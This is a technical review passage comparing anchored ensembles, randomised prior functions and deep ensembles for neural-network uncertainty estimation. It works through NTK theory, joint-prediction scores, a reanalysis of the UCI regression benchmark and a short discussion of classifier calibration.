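The term $x^Ta$ is a fixed random function, and $x^T\phi$ is a trainable model with ordinary weight decay. In the one-weight model, a member with anchor 1.0 has a trained weight of 1.5. In the new form, the random function predicts 1 at $x = 1$, where the target is 2, so the trainable part minimises $(1 - \phi)^2 + \phi^2$. This gives $\phi = 0.5$, and the sum is again 1.5. Osband and colleagues also add noise to the targets, which both forms need to sample the exact posterior.

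Splitting $f_{a + \phi}$ into $f_a + f_\phi$ is the step that fails in a neural network. For a single ReLU unit $\max(0, wx)$ with $x = 1$, $a = 1$ and $\phi = -2$, the summed weight gives $\max(0, -1) = 0$, but adding the outputs for the separate weights gives $1 + 0 = 1$. Anchoring therefore defines a prior over weights, and the network determines the resulting prior over functions, while a randomised prior function defines the prior over functions directly.

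Osband and colleagues think that, for deep networks, adding a fixed random function to each member's output is better than anchoring its weights. A network has a huge number of weights and usually few outputs, so a small pull on each weight may have little effect on its predictions. They also want to separate the prior from the starting weights, which affect how well the network trains.

Osband and colleagues tested both methods on an exploration problem designed to be very hard. A program moves through a grid with $N$ rows, falling one row per step and choosing left or right each time. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, and only a program that goes right at every step collects a reward of 1 at the end. A program that tries actions at random needs on the order of $2^N$ attempts, or about $10^{18}$ for $N = 60$. They compared three ensembles of 20 small networks, all trained on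 resampled data: one with no prior, one with a penalty that pulled each network back to its random starting weights, and one with added random functions.

Only the ensemble with random functions solved large grids, in a time that grew roughly as $N^3$. Anchoring the networks at their starting weights gave little or no benefit at any penalty strength. But the experiment tested no other anchors, and the two priors had different scales. The best setting multiplied the random functions by 10, while the anchors had no multiplier. Wider, separately drawn anchors might have done better. In a second task, swinging up a pole on a cart, only the ensemble with random functions earned any positive reward, but that comparison had no anchored ensemble.

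### Where the spread comes from in a very wide network

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out exactly what each member predicts when the networks are infinitely wide. They build on earlier proofs that such a network behaves during training like a linear function of its weights, because each weight barely moves from its starting value. The neural tangent kernel describes how training changes that linear function. For inputs $x$ and $x'$ it is

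$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

which measures how much a training step that changes the prediction at $x'$ also changes the prediction at $x$. As the width grows, the kernel stops depending on the random starting weights and stays constant during training.

Let $f_0$ be the function that the network computes before training, $X$ the training inputs and $Y$ their targets. Gradient descent on squared error, run to convergence, gives

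$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\big(Y - f_0(X)\big).$$

Each member keeps its starting prediction $f_0$ and adds a correction, which spreads the starting errors at the training points to other inputs. The part of the correction that involves $Y$ is the same for every member, so all the disagreement comes from the part of $f_0$ that the correction does not remove. That part is zero at the training points, so all members agree there.

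Suppose there is one training point $x_1$ with target 2 and a test point $x$, and that $\Theta$ equals 2 at each point and 1.4 between them. The correction at $x$ is then $1.4/2 = 0.7$ times the starting error at $x_1$. A member that starts with predictions of 0.5 at $x_1$ and 0.8 at $x$ ends at $0.8 + 0.7 \times 1.5 = 1.85$ at $x$. Another that starts with −0.5 and −0.6 at those points ends at $-0.6 + 0.7 \times 2.5 = 1.15$. If every member started from the zero function, they would all end at 1.4.

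A deep ensemble of very wide networks trained on squared error is not a set of samples from any Bayesian posterior, although this formula resembles a method for sampling a Gaussian process posterior. That method draws a function from the prior and corrects it to pass through the data. For noise-free data, the result is an exact posterior sample only if the prior draw and the correction use the same kernel. In a wide network, the starting function is a draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel, $K$, comes from the random network, but the correction uses $\Theta$. When all layers train, $\Theta$ equals $K$ plus a contribution from every layer before the last.

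He and colleagues add the missing variance by hand. For each member they take a second random set of starting weights, set its last layer to zero, and call the result $\theta^*$. The member's prediction then includes a fixed function

$$\delta(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta_0)\cdot\theta^*,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the member's own starting weights. In the limit of infinite width, $\delta$ is a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel $\Theta - K$ and is independent of $f_0$. The sum $f_0 + \delta$ is then a draw with kernel $\Theta$, which matches the correction, and each trained member is an exact posterior sample. The method is a randomised prior function in which the mathematics dictates the random function. It adds very little computation to a deep ensemble.

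To continue the example, suppose that $K$ equals 1 at each point and 0.5 between them. The variance of the members' predictions at $x$ is then:

| Method | Calculation | Variance at $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Train the last layer only (posterior with kernel $K$) | $1 - 0.5^2$ | 0.75 |
| Deep ensemble, all layers trained | $1 - 2(0.7)(0.5) + 0.7^2$ | 0.79 |
| Deep ensemble with $\delta$ added (posterior with kernel $\Theta$) | $2 - 1.4^2/2$ | 1.02 |

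He et al. prove that their modified ensemble is never more confident than a deep ensemble in this limit. The two have the same mean prediction.

He and colleagues also analysed an ensemble with noisy targets and a penalty that pulls each member towards its own starting weights. Its variance never exceeds that of the modified ensemble either. In a linear model, combining noisy targets with anchors gives the exact posterior, because the anchor's predictions carry the full variance of the prior. But when a wide network starts at its anchor, the anchor's predictions are $f_0$, whose variance comes from $K$ rather than $\Theta$. The proof does not cover the main method of Pearce and colleagues, in which the anchors are separate from the starting weights. He and colleagues avoided separate anchors because the linear description holds only near the starting weights.

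### What the added function did in experiments

The first test used 20 training points in two clusters, drawn from the curve $y = x\sin x$ with a little noise. The networks had two hidden layers of 512 units. Only the ensemble with $\delta$ matched the variance of the exact posterior with kernel $\Theta$. The deep ensemble and the ensemble anchored at its starting weights were overconfident away from the clusters.

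He and colleagues ran a larger test on records of flight delays in 2008, ordered by date. They trained models with a learned variance on the first 700,000 flights and tested them on blocks of 100,000 flights from the rest of the year. The modified ensembles had a slightly worse NLL than deep ensembles on the first test block and a better one on the later blocks, where the data had shifted more. One would expect this from extra variance, which worsens the NLL a little when the model is right and improves it when the model is wrong.

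The results on images were mixed. In ensembles of ten networks trained on MNIST digits, the added function raised the error on MNIST by about 0.2 percentage points but made the ensembles much less confident on NotMNIST, a set of letters they had never seen. In larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered the ordinary test error but made no clear difference to confidence on SVHN. All these classifiers were trained by regression on the class labels, with a temperature fitted afterwards, whereas ordinary deep ensembles are trained with cross-entropy. Their results also depended on the size of the labels relative to the random functions. Changing this ratio trades performance on ordinary inputs against performance on unfamiliar ones.

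The theory describes infinitely wide networks, whose internal features do not change during training. The features of practical networks do change, an important difference that He and colleagues did not correct for.

### Spread that measures the width of the network

Ensemble members that start from the zero function do not disagree if they are infinitely wide, but at finite width they do, because each has its own random features. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, ask what this remaining disagreement measures.

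They study random feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so that only the output weights train. Each model has more features than there are training points ($D > N$), which lets it fit the data exactly. Training starts from zero and picks the exact fit with the smallest weights. Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such models equals the prediction of one infinitely wide model, $h_\infty$. The variance among the members is then

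$$\text{Var}\big[h(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h(x) - h_\infty(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

The expected squared change in the prediction from replacing a member with an infinitely wide model reflects the size of the network, whereas model uncertainty reflects the amount of data.

The two coincide, up to a scale, only under a strong assumption. If the features behave like independent Gaussian draws, the variance is

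$$\text{Var}\big[h(x)\big] = r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D - N - 1},$$

where $r^2(x)$ is the Gaussian process posterior variance and $\lVert h_\infty\rVert$ measures the size of the fitted function. The first factor grows away from the data, as it should. The second has two odd consequences. With 6 training points, widening the models from 200 to 400 features changes the divisor from 193 to 393, which halves the stated uncertainty although nobody has collected any more data. And if every target is zero, the fitted function is zero and so is the variance at every input. The zero-target result holds without the Gaussian assumption too, and it is the failure that Osband and colleagues described, in which a program that has only seen zero rewards predicts zero everywhere with full confidence.

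Without the Gaussian assumption, even the shape of the ensemble variance can differ from that of the Gaussian process variance. With 6 training points and 200 ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that the two variances differed substantially across the range of inputs. If a small zero-centred penalty is added, the ensemble average and the infinitely wide model differ by at most an amount proportional to the penalty's strength, so their equivalence without the penalty still roughly holds.

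The same theory implies that an ensemble should predict about as well as one larger model with the same total number of parameters. Dern and colleagues confirmed this with random features and with three-layer networks trained on 12,000 house prices from California. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* had likewise found that an ensemble's predictions closely track those of a single wider network.

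It is less certain how far this critique applies to real deep ensembles. Their members train all their layers, start from nonzero functions and end in different basins, and each of these adds disagreement that random feature models lack. The critique also doesn't transfer to anchored ensembles. He and colleagues note that very wide networks give exact samples from the posterior with kernel $K$ when only the last layer is trained and the output weights start from random values instead of zero. The spread then comes from the random starting function, and it remains when the width goes to infinity and when all the targets are zero. Anchors drawn from the prior play the same role.

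### Predictions made jointly

Most tests of ensembles score one prediction at a time, which can miss the disagreement that these methods add. Suppose two similar inputs each have a label of 0 or 1. One member of a two-network ensemble gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 at both inputs, and the other gives it 0.1 at both, so the ensemble's average is 0.5 at each input. A single network that predicts 0.5 at each input gets the same scores as the ensemble, whichever labels are correct.

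The difference appears when both labels are scored together. The ensemble multiplies each member's two probabilities and then averages over the members, so it gives the outcome "both labels are 1" a probability of $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41$. The single network gives it 0.25. If both labels are 1, the joint NLL is 0.89 for the ensemble and 1.39 for the single network. If the labels are instead two independent coin flips, the ensemble does worse on average, 1.65 against 1.39. A joint score can therefore distinguish model uncertainty, which makes labels informative about one another, from data noise, which doesn't. This matters when learning from labels one at a time. After the first label comes out as 1, the ensemble's forecast for the second rises from 0.5 to 0.82, while the single network's stays at 0.5.

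In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues used joint scores to compare a plain ensemble, an ensemble with prior functions, and an ensemble with both prior functions and bootstrapping.

In linear regression, the ensemble with prior functions alone is an anchored ensemble, and how close it can come to the posterior depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the signal under the prior divided by the noise variance. Let $\gamma_i$ be the ratio along direction $i$ of the input space, $\bar\gamma$ the average over the $d$ directions and $T$ the number of observations. If the ensemble's mean is correct, its expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior is at least

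$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\frac{1 + T\bar\gamma}{1 + T\gamma_i}.$$

With equal ratios, the bound is zero. With two directions, ratios of 1.9 and 0.1 and 100 observations, it is 0.79 whatever the anchor scale. This is because the exact anchor covariance derived earlier grows with the precision of the data, so a single scale can match it only when the data are equally precise in every direction. Adding noise to the targets corrects the mismatch in each direction separately.

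Dwaracherla and colleagues then moved to neural networks, adding prior functions to the outputs instead of using anchors. On synthetic classification problems with labels generated by random two-layer networks, none of the ensembles was measurably better than a single network when predictions were scored one at a time. When predictions for ten inputs were scored jointly, the plain ensemble beat the single network, and adding prior functions improved the scores much further. Bootstrapping helped only when the same settings had to be used for every problem, so it mainly made up for poor tuning.

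The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar. The researchers averaged over training sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 50,000 images, which gives much weight to cases where data is scarce and model uncertainty is high. With 100 members, the plain ensemble and the ensemble with prior functions scored similarly on single predictions, but the ensemble with prior functions scored far better on joint predictions. The gap was smaller with 10 members. Bootstrapping did not improve on well-tuned prior functions, and training each member on only half the images made both scores worse.

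The result changed when some classes had noisier labels than others. A quarter of the images in five of the ten classes received a random label from the other five. Prior functions now gave almost no improvement over a plain ensemble, possibly because small random convolutional networks are a poor prior for this problem. Mild bootstrapping, with each member keeping 75% or 90% of the images, clearly improved the joint scores, and the 90% version improved single predictions too.

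Better joint predictions should lead to better decisions. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested this on a small bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of four actions and sees only that action's reward. Before each choice, the program draws one ensemble member at random and takes the action that member rates highest. The rewards followed a linear model with a different noise level for each action. The plain ensemble lost the most reward because its members were identical, so the random draws did not lead the program to try actions that looked worse at first. Prior functions greatly reduced the loss, and adding bootstrapping reduced it further.

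## Error and log-likelihood in regression

Pearce and colleagues compared anchored and deep ensembles on ten regression data sets from the UCI repository. The anchored ensembles had lower error on nine but a better NLL on only four. The two sets of networks differed in much more than the penalty, so we can't tell from the scores alone what anchoring contributes.

### The UCI benchmark

Both evaluations followed a 2015 protocol. Each ensemble had five networks, each with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, and the scores are averages over 20 random splits into 90% training and 10% test data. For the two largest data sets, Protein and Song, the networks had 100 hidden units, with five splits for Protein and one for Song.

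The table orders the data sets by the noise variance that Pearce and colleagues chose using held-out data. They apparently rescaled each target to a variance of 1, so a value of 0.5 means that noise makes up about half of the target's variance. Lower is better for both scores.

| Data set | Examples | Estimated noise | RMSE, deep | RMSE, anchored | NLL, deep | NLL, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
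| Energy | 768 | 10⁻⁷ | 2.09 | 0.35 | 1.38 | 0.96 |
| Naval | 11,934 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.63 | −7.17 |
| Yacht | 308 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.58 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 0.37 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 | −1.20 | −1.09 |
| Power | 9,568 | 0.05 | 4.11 | 4.07 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 0.05 | 6.03 | 4.87 | 3.06 | 2.97 |
| Boston | 506 | 0.08 | 3.28 | 3.09 | 2.41 | 2.52 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 0.5 | 4.71 | 4.36 | 2.83 | 2.89 |
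| Wine | 1,599 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Song | 515,345 | 0.7 | 8.89 | 8.82 | 3.35 | 3.60 |

Anchored ensembles have clearly better NLL on the three data sets with almost no noise. Deep ensembles do better on Protein and Song, two of the noisiest, and on Kin8nm. The deep ensemble's −1.20 on Kin8nm is lower, and therefore better, than the anchored ensemble's −1.09, although Pearce and colleagues print the −1.09 in bold as the better result. On the other four data sets the two methods differ by at most 0.11, and the anchored ensemble is better only on Concrete.

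The published error bars seem to measure different things. Pearce and colleagues report standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in the average over the splits. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues don't label theirs, but they are probably standard deviations. On Boston they report an RMSE of 3.28 ± 1.00. If 1.00 were a standard error over 20 splits, the standard deviation would be about 4.5, which is implausibly large for a positive quantity that averages 3.28. If the figures are standard deviations, the anchored ensemble leads on Energy by about three standard errors, the deep ensemble leads on Boston by about one and a half, and the two tie on Wine.

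Pearce and colleagues suggest that anchored ensembles do best on low-noise data because most of the uncertainty there is about the function between data points, which anchoring captures well. They concede that the learned variance gives deep ensembles an advantage on noisy data. But how the two ensembles were trained could also explain the low-noise results.

### What differed besides the anchors

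Pearce and colleagues copied the deep ensemble scores for this comparison from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' 2017 paper rather than training their own deep ensembles. The networks in the 2017 paper trained for 40 epochs. The anchored networks trained for 500 to 3,000 epochs, with the batch size, learning rate and decay rate tuned for each data set.

Epoch counts exaggerate the difference in training on large data sets, because Pearce and colleagues used very large batches there. The next table estimates weight updates per network, assuming that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used their default batch size of 100 in these experiments.

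| Data set | Updates, deep | Updates, anchored | Deep RMSE ÷ anchored RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 120 | 15,000 | 2.8 |
| Energy | 280 | 22,000 | 6.0 |
| Concrete | 400 | 30,000 | 1.2 |
| Protein | 16,500 | 18,000 | 1.1 |
| Song | 186,000 | 7,500 | 1.0 |

The deep ensembles received the least training on the small data sets, two of which, Energy and Yacht, have almost no noise. Noise limits how low the error can go, so on noisier data a poorly trained network can't do much worse than a well-trained one. On Energy and Yacht that limit is close to zero, and each additional update can reduce the error. Much of the anchored ensemble's advantage at low noise could therefore come from longer training. On Protein, where the numbers of updates are similar, the errors differ by only 8%.

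Results for Monte Carlo dropout on the same benchmark show how much training and tuning can change a method's score. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on at prediction time and averages many random passes through one network. Its original NLL on Energy was 1.99. In a 2018 study, Mukhoti and colleagues lowered it to 1.72 by training the networks to convergence, and to 1.21 by also tuning the settings. The total improvement of 0.78 is nearly twice the anchored ensemble's lead over the deep ensemble on Energy.

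The tuning may also have favoured the anchored ensembles. Pearce and colleagues chose the settings on a single split of the data, and each of the 20 test sets is a random tenth of the same data, so most test examples had probably already been used in the tuning. They chose only a few settings, so the effect is likely to be small.

Pearce and colleagues themselves doubted the benchmark because of a result in their appendix. They trained one ordinary network with weight decay and gave it a constant predicted variance. Its NLL on Energy was 0.57, better than either ensemble's. It also beat the anchored ensemble on Kin8nm (−1.17 against −1.09) and the deep ensemble on Naval (−6.58 against −5.63). Such a network predicts the same variance for easy and hard inputs, so it shouldn't do well on a test of uncertainty. It did badly on Yacht, with an NLL of 1.50.

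### Separating error from variance

A simple calculation shows how much of each NLL comes from the size of the errors. For a model that states the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every test input, as in the first section's example, the average NLL is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is smallest when $\sigma$ equals the RMSE. The smallest value is

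$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\,\text{RMSE}^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

No forecast with a constant variance can beat this score on the same test set. A model can beat it only if its variance is larger where its errors are larger. If a model scores worse, its variance is the wrong size or varies in a way that doesn't match its errors.

The table compares this limit with the reported scores. Naval is missing because both RMSE values round to 0.00.

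| Data set | Deep, constant-variance limit | Deep, reported | Anchored, constant-variance limit | Anchored, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.16 | 1.38 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Yacht | 1.88 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Kin8nm | −0.99 | −1.20 | −1.24 | −1.09 |
| Power | 2.83 | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.83 |
| Concrete | 3.22 | 3.06 | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| Boston | 2.61 | 2.41 | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| Protein | 2.97 | 2.83 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
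| Wine | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Song | 3.60 | 3.35 | 3.60 | 3.60 |

The deep ensemble beats its limit on all nine data sets. The anchored ensemble is within 0.03 of its limit on six of them, so its variance did about as well there as one well-chosen constant. This is expected when a fixed noise variance makes up most of the total. The anchored ensemble had lower error, but the deep ensemble gained log-likelihood from a variance that changes with the input. On Protein, the deep ensemble's larger errors lowered its log-likelihood by 0.08, but its variance raised it by 0.14.

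The check is approximate because the published scores are averages over splits. If a model had an RMSE of 1 on one split and 3 on another, the average of 2 would give a limit of 2.11, but the two separate limits, 1.42 and 2.52, average 1.97. A model can therefore appear to beat the limit without an informative variance. This effect is too small to explain the main results. If the deep ensemble's error bars are standard deviations, the effect is about 0.05 on Boston and Yacht, where the deep ensemble beat its limit by 0.20 and 0.70. Song has only one split, so averaging does not contribute to the gain of 0.25 there.

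A closer approximation to the Bayesian posterior would not have closed the gap on the noisy data. Pearce and colleagues also ran the matching Gaussian process, with the same prior and constant noise, and it scored almost the same as the anchored ensemble, at 2.88 on Protein and 3.62 on Song. They had to train it on fewer rows (10,000 for Protein and 20,000 for Song), but its scores still suggest that the constant noise was the main limitation. The anchored loss that Sengupta and colleagues used removes this limitation by learning the variance.

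### Why the anchored ensemble missed its limit on Energy

The anchored ensemble's NLL on Energy was 0.96, but it would have been 0.37 with a constant variance matched to the ensemble's errors. Because the noise variance is only $10^{-7}$, nearly all of the predicted variance comes from disagreement among the five networks. Their predictions sometimes land close together by chance, which makes the estimated variance far too small. The NLL divides the squared error by this variance, so it becomes very large at those points.

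In an idealised case, the target and the members' predictions are independent draws from one Gaussian of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $s^2$ be the variance estimated from the members. The average of $1/s^2$, which scales the squared error in the NLL, is $2/\sigma^2$ with five members and $1.29/\sigma^2$ with ten. Once the logarithm term and the small gain from a better mean are included, the expected NLL is 0.42 lower with ten members than with five.

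Pearce and colleagues also trained ensembles of ten networks. On Energy, the NLL fell from 0.96 to 0.52, close to the idealised figure, while the RMSE fell only from 0.35 to 0.34. On Yacht, the NLL fell from 0.37 to 0.18. Going from five members to ten therefore improved the NLL on Energy by more than the anchored ensemble's lead over the deep ensemble. An anchored ensemble with constant noise near zero needs more members than a deep ensemble, because each member of a deep ensemble also predicts its own variance. The bias towards small variances predicted by the linear theory could add to the problem.

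The disagreement between ensemble members still held useful information. On Yacht, the anchored ensemble beat its constant-variance limit by 0.49. The noise was the same for every input, so the ranking of easy and hard inputs must have come from the disagreement.

On Naval, the anchored ensemble scored −7.17 and the Gaussian process −10.05. Using ten members improved the anchored ensemble's score only to −7.29. The gap probably remains because networks with 50 hidden units and finite training could not fit nearly noise-free data as closely as exact inference can. Naval was one of the anchored ensemble's clearest wins over the deep ensemble, but also the dataset where it was furthest from the Gaussian process, its Bayesian reference.

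### What the learned variance costs

A network that learns its variance often predicts the mean slightly less well. The derivative of the Gaussian NLL with respect to the predicted mean is

$$\frac{\mu(x) - y}{\sigma^2(x)},$$

so the predicted variance scales how strongly each example corrects the mean. If a network misses two targets by 1 each and gives them variances of 0.1 and 10, the first pulls on the mean a hundred times as hard as the second. An example that the network fits badly early on can get a large variance and then have little influence. With squared error, both examples pull equally.

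Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles with squared error and with negative log-likelihood, and their appendix shows the trade-off between error and log-likelihood. The variance of the squared-error ensemble came only from disagreement among its members, with no noise term.

| Data set | RMSE, squared error | RMSE, learned variance | NLL, squared error | NLL, one network with learned variance | NLL, five networks with learned variance |
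|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.09 | 3.28 | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 5.73 | 6.03 | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.61 | 2.09 | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Protein | 4.49 | 4.71 | 40.98 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

Squared error gave the better mean on all four, although on Yacht it was much worse, with an RMSE of 2.78 against 1.58. The squared-error ensemble's NLL was very poor throughout the table because disagreement among its members alone understated the uncertainty, as it had on the song data. Adding five more members lowered the NLL from 17.28 to 10.61 on Boston and from 9.54 to 6.70 on Energy, but a single network with a learned variance still had a far lower NLL.

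In the Energy row, changing the loss lowered the RMSE from 2.09 to 1.61, with everything else apparently the same. The anchored ensemble reached 0.35, so the loss can account for only about a quarter of the gap in error between the two methods, which leaves the rest to the training, the tuning and the penalty.

On Energy, a single network with a learned variance had an RMSE of 2.11 and an NLL of 1.61. This NLL is below the constant-variance limit of 2.17 for that RMSE, so the learned variance was informative even without an ensemble. On Concrete, the same network's NLL of 3.22 equalled its limit, and on Boston its NLL was only 0.02 below the limit. The deep ensemble's gains on those two data sets appeared only with five members, so they came from combining the networks and not from the learned variance alone.

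### Training both ensembles under one protocol

Rerunning both methods with the same data splits and tuning procedure removes most of these differences. Lorsung (2021) did this for six of the UCI data sets in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*. Each split used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and Lorsung chose the hyperparameters by grid search on the validation data. The table puts the resulting RMSE beside the values from the original papers. "Ordinary" means an ensemble without anchors.

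| Data set | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, rerun | Anchored, original | Anchored, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.09 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Yacht | 1.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Kin8nm | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Concrete | 6.03 | 4.48 | 4.87 | 4.61 |
| Boston | 3.28 | 2.78 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| Wine | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

In the rerun, the ordinary ensemble had a lower error than the anchored ensemble on four of the six datasets and tied on the other two. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between splits, which for the ordinary ensemble was 0.24 on Yacht and 0.57 on Concrete. The gap was clearest on Energy, where the error was 0.42 ± 0.06 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.53 ± 0.06 for the anchored ensemble.

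The ordinary ensemble's error on Energy fell to a fifth of its 2017 value, which is strong evidence that the 2017 scores understate how well an ensemble without anchors can perform on small data sets. The anchored ensemble's error rose from 0.35 to 0.53. Error on Energy depended more on who trained the ensemble than on whether it had anchors.

Lorsung gives no log-likelihood for any of the ensembles, so the rerun settles the question for error only. Lorsung tested uncertainty by leaving the middle third of the data along one input feature out of training. A good method should be more uncertain inside that gap than outside it. Following a 2019 argument by Yao and colleagues, Lorsung doesn't rely on log-likelihood here, because it favors a variance that matches the scatter of the targets and can be high even when a model's uncertainty doesn't rise where data are missing.

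The next table shows how much larger the model uncertainty was inside the gap than outside it, for six combinations of data set and feature.

| Data set and feature | Ordinary ensemble | Anchored ensemble | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht, Froude number | +27% ± 12 | +9% ± 24 | +72% ± 20 |
| Concrete, cement | +121% ± 27 | +93% ± 26 | +76% ± 15 |
| Concrete, superplasticizer | +163% ± 27 | +149% ± 31 | +119% ± 20 |
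| Boston, rooms per dwelling | −6% ± 11 | −9% ± 11 | −16% ± 7 |
| Boston, lower-status population | +19% ± 11 | +10% ± 11 | −2% ± 9 |
| Boston, pupils per teacher | +40% ± 16 | +31% ± 22 | +18% ± 13 |

Lorsung counts a gap as detected when the increase in uncertainty is more than one standard deviation above zero. By that rule, the ordinary ensemble detected five gaps, the Gaussian process four and the anchored ensemble three. The ordinary ensemble also had the lower error in ten of the twelve comparisons inside and outside the gaps. These results don't favour anchors, but the increase is relative, so a method that is already fairly uncertain near the data will show a smaller rise in the gap.

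In a synthetic test, the inputs lay in a ring (in two dimensions) or a shell (in three) around an empty centre, and the target was the distance from the centre. The ensembles matched the Gaussian process closely in one dimension, began to overestimate the uncertainty in two, and overestimated it greatly in three, where their estimates were mostly noise. The linear theory predicts that anchored ensembles understate variance, but real networks can overstate it.

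The anchored ensemble did better than the ordinary ensemble in one of Lorsung's three optimisation tests. Bayesian optimisation fits a model to the values of a function measured so far and uses the model's uncertainty to choose where to measure next. On Hartmann6, a six-input function with many local minima, the anchored ensemble was 0.23 ± 0.21 from the best possible value after 200 steps, compared with 0.68 ± 0.28 for the ordinary ensemble. The Gaussian process came within 0.01. On a simpler function with two inputs, the ensembles tied at 0.01. When tuning a support vector machine, the ordinary ensemble was slightly ahead, at 1.13 against 1.18 for the anchored ensemble. One favourable result out of three is weak evidence, but it comes from a task where the uncertainty affects the decisions.

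Pearce and colleagues also ran one regression comparison under equal conditions, as part of a control task. Networks learned to predict the next state of a simulated cart with a pole, and a planner used the predictions to swing the pole up. The researchers added noise of variance 0.001, 0.002 or 0.005 to the state. All the ensembles did about equally well at the lowest noise level. Every method got worse as the noise increased, but the anchored ensemble declined least, followed by the unregularised ensemble. Carefully tuned early stopping of the unregularised ensemble narrowed the gap but did not close it.

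This is the opposite of the UCI pattern, where anchored ensembles did best with almost no noise. It fits a simpler explanation, that the penalty protects against fitting noise and so matters more when there is more of it. Performance was measured by task success over five runs, which doesn't separate better predictions from better uncertainty estimates.

### The loss function in a 2026 study

Recent work confirms that a regression ensemble's results depend heavily on how it represents noise. In *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, Young and Keshav (2026) estimated the amount of plant matter in each patch of forest from satellite images and sparse laser measurements from NASA's GEDI mission. Their baselines included two ensembles of five networks with the same architecture, tested in the Guaviare region of Colombia. They trained one on squared error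 and used the members' disagreement as its variance. The other was a deep ensemble with a learned variance.

They kept test areas away from training areas because neighbouring forest is similar and would make the test too easy. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The z-score in the table is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation, so the z-scores should have a standard deviation of 1.

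| Measure | Ideal | Squared error | Learned variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE (log scale) | 0 | 0.212 | 0.204 |
| Spread of z-scores | 1 | 10.26 | 1.76 |
| Targets within one standard deviation | 68.3% | 41.8% | 71.4% |
| Targets within two | 95.4% | 69.8% | 90.5% |
| Targets within three | 99.7% | 82.3% | 96.5% |

The models trained with a learned variance and with squared error had nearly the same error, so learning the variance did not worsen the mean here. Their uncertainty estimates were very different. The second term of the Gaussian NLL is half the average squared z-score, and it equals 0.5 for a calibrated model. Calculated from the reported spreads, it is about 1.5 for the learned variance and about 53 for squared error.

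The deep ensemble was still overconfident in a minority of its predictions. Its one-standard-deviation coverage was slightly above the ideal, but too many targets fell outside two and three standard deviations. Young and Keshav's own method, an attentive neural process that bases each prediction on nearby measurements as well as on the satellite images, had a z-score spread of 1.00 and an RMSE of 0.199.

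Young and Keshav did not test an anchored ensemble. Their squared-error ensemble is a poor stand-in for one because it adds no constant noise variance to the disagreement between members. The study therefore measures the harm from leaving noise out altogether. On the UCI data, using a constant variance instead of a learned one did much less harm, worsening NLL by at most 0.25 on the noisy data sets.

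## Calibration of classifiers on ordinary and shifted data

A classifier has no separate variance output, so its class probabilities have to express its uncertainty. An ensemble averages its members' probabilities, which usually makes it more accurate and less confident than a single member. Lower confidence improves calibration if the members are overconfident and harms it if they are not.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

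Suppose that one member gives a picture a probability of 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog, and another gives 0.2 for cat and 0.8 for dog. Each has a confidence of 0.8, but their average is 0.5 for both classes. If both had preferred cat, with 0.8 and 0.6, the average would have been 0.7, which is also the average of the two confidences. In general,

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_{m,k},$$

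where $p_{m,k}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$. The two sides are equal only when all members can agree on a top class. Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, make the same point with entropy: the entropy of an average is at least the average of the members' entropies.

Suppose an ensemble has two members that classify images into two classes. Each member is right on 80% of images and always has a confidence of 0.8, so both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and that the ensemble picks a class at random when they disagree.

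| Members | Share of images | Ensemble confidence | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 68% | 0.80 | 94% |
| Differ | 32% | 0.50 | 50% |

The ensemble is underconfident on the 68% of images where its members agree, so its ECE is $0.68 \times 0.14 \approx 0.10$, although each member has an ECE of zero. A third member of the same kind would raise accuracy from 80% to 90% and leave average confidence at 70%, so the gap between them would grow.

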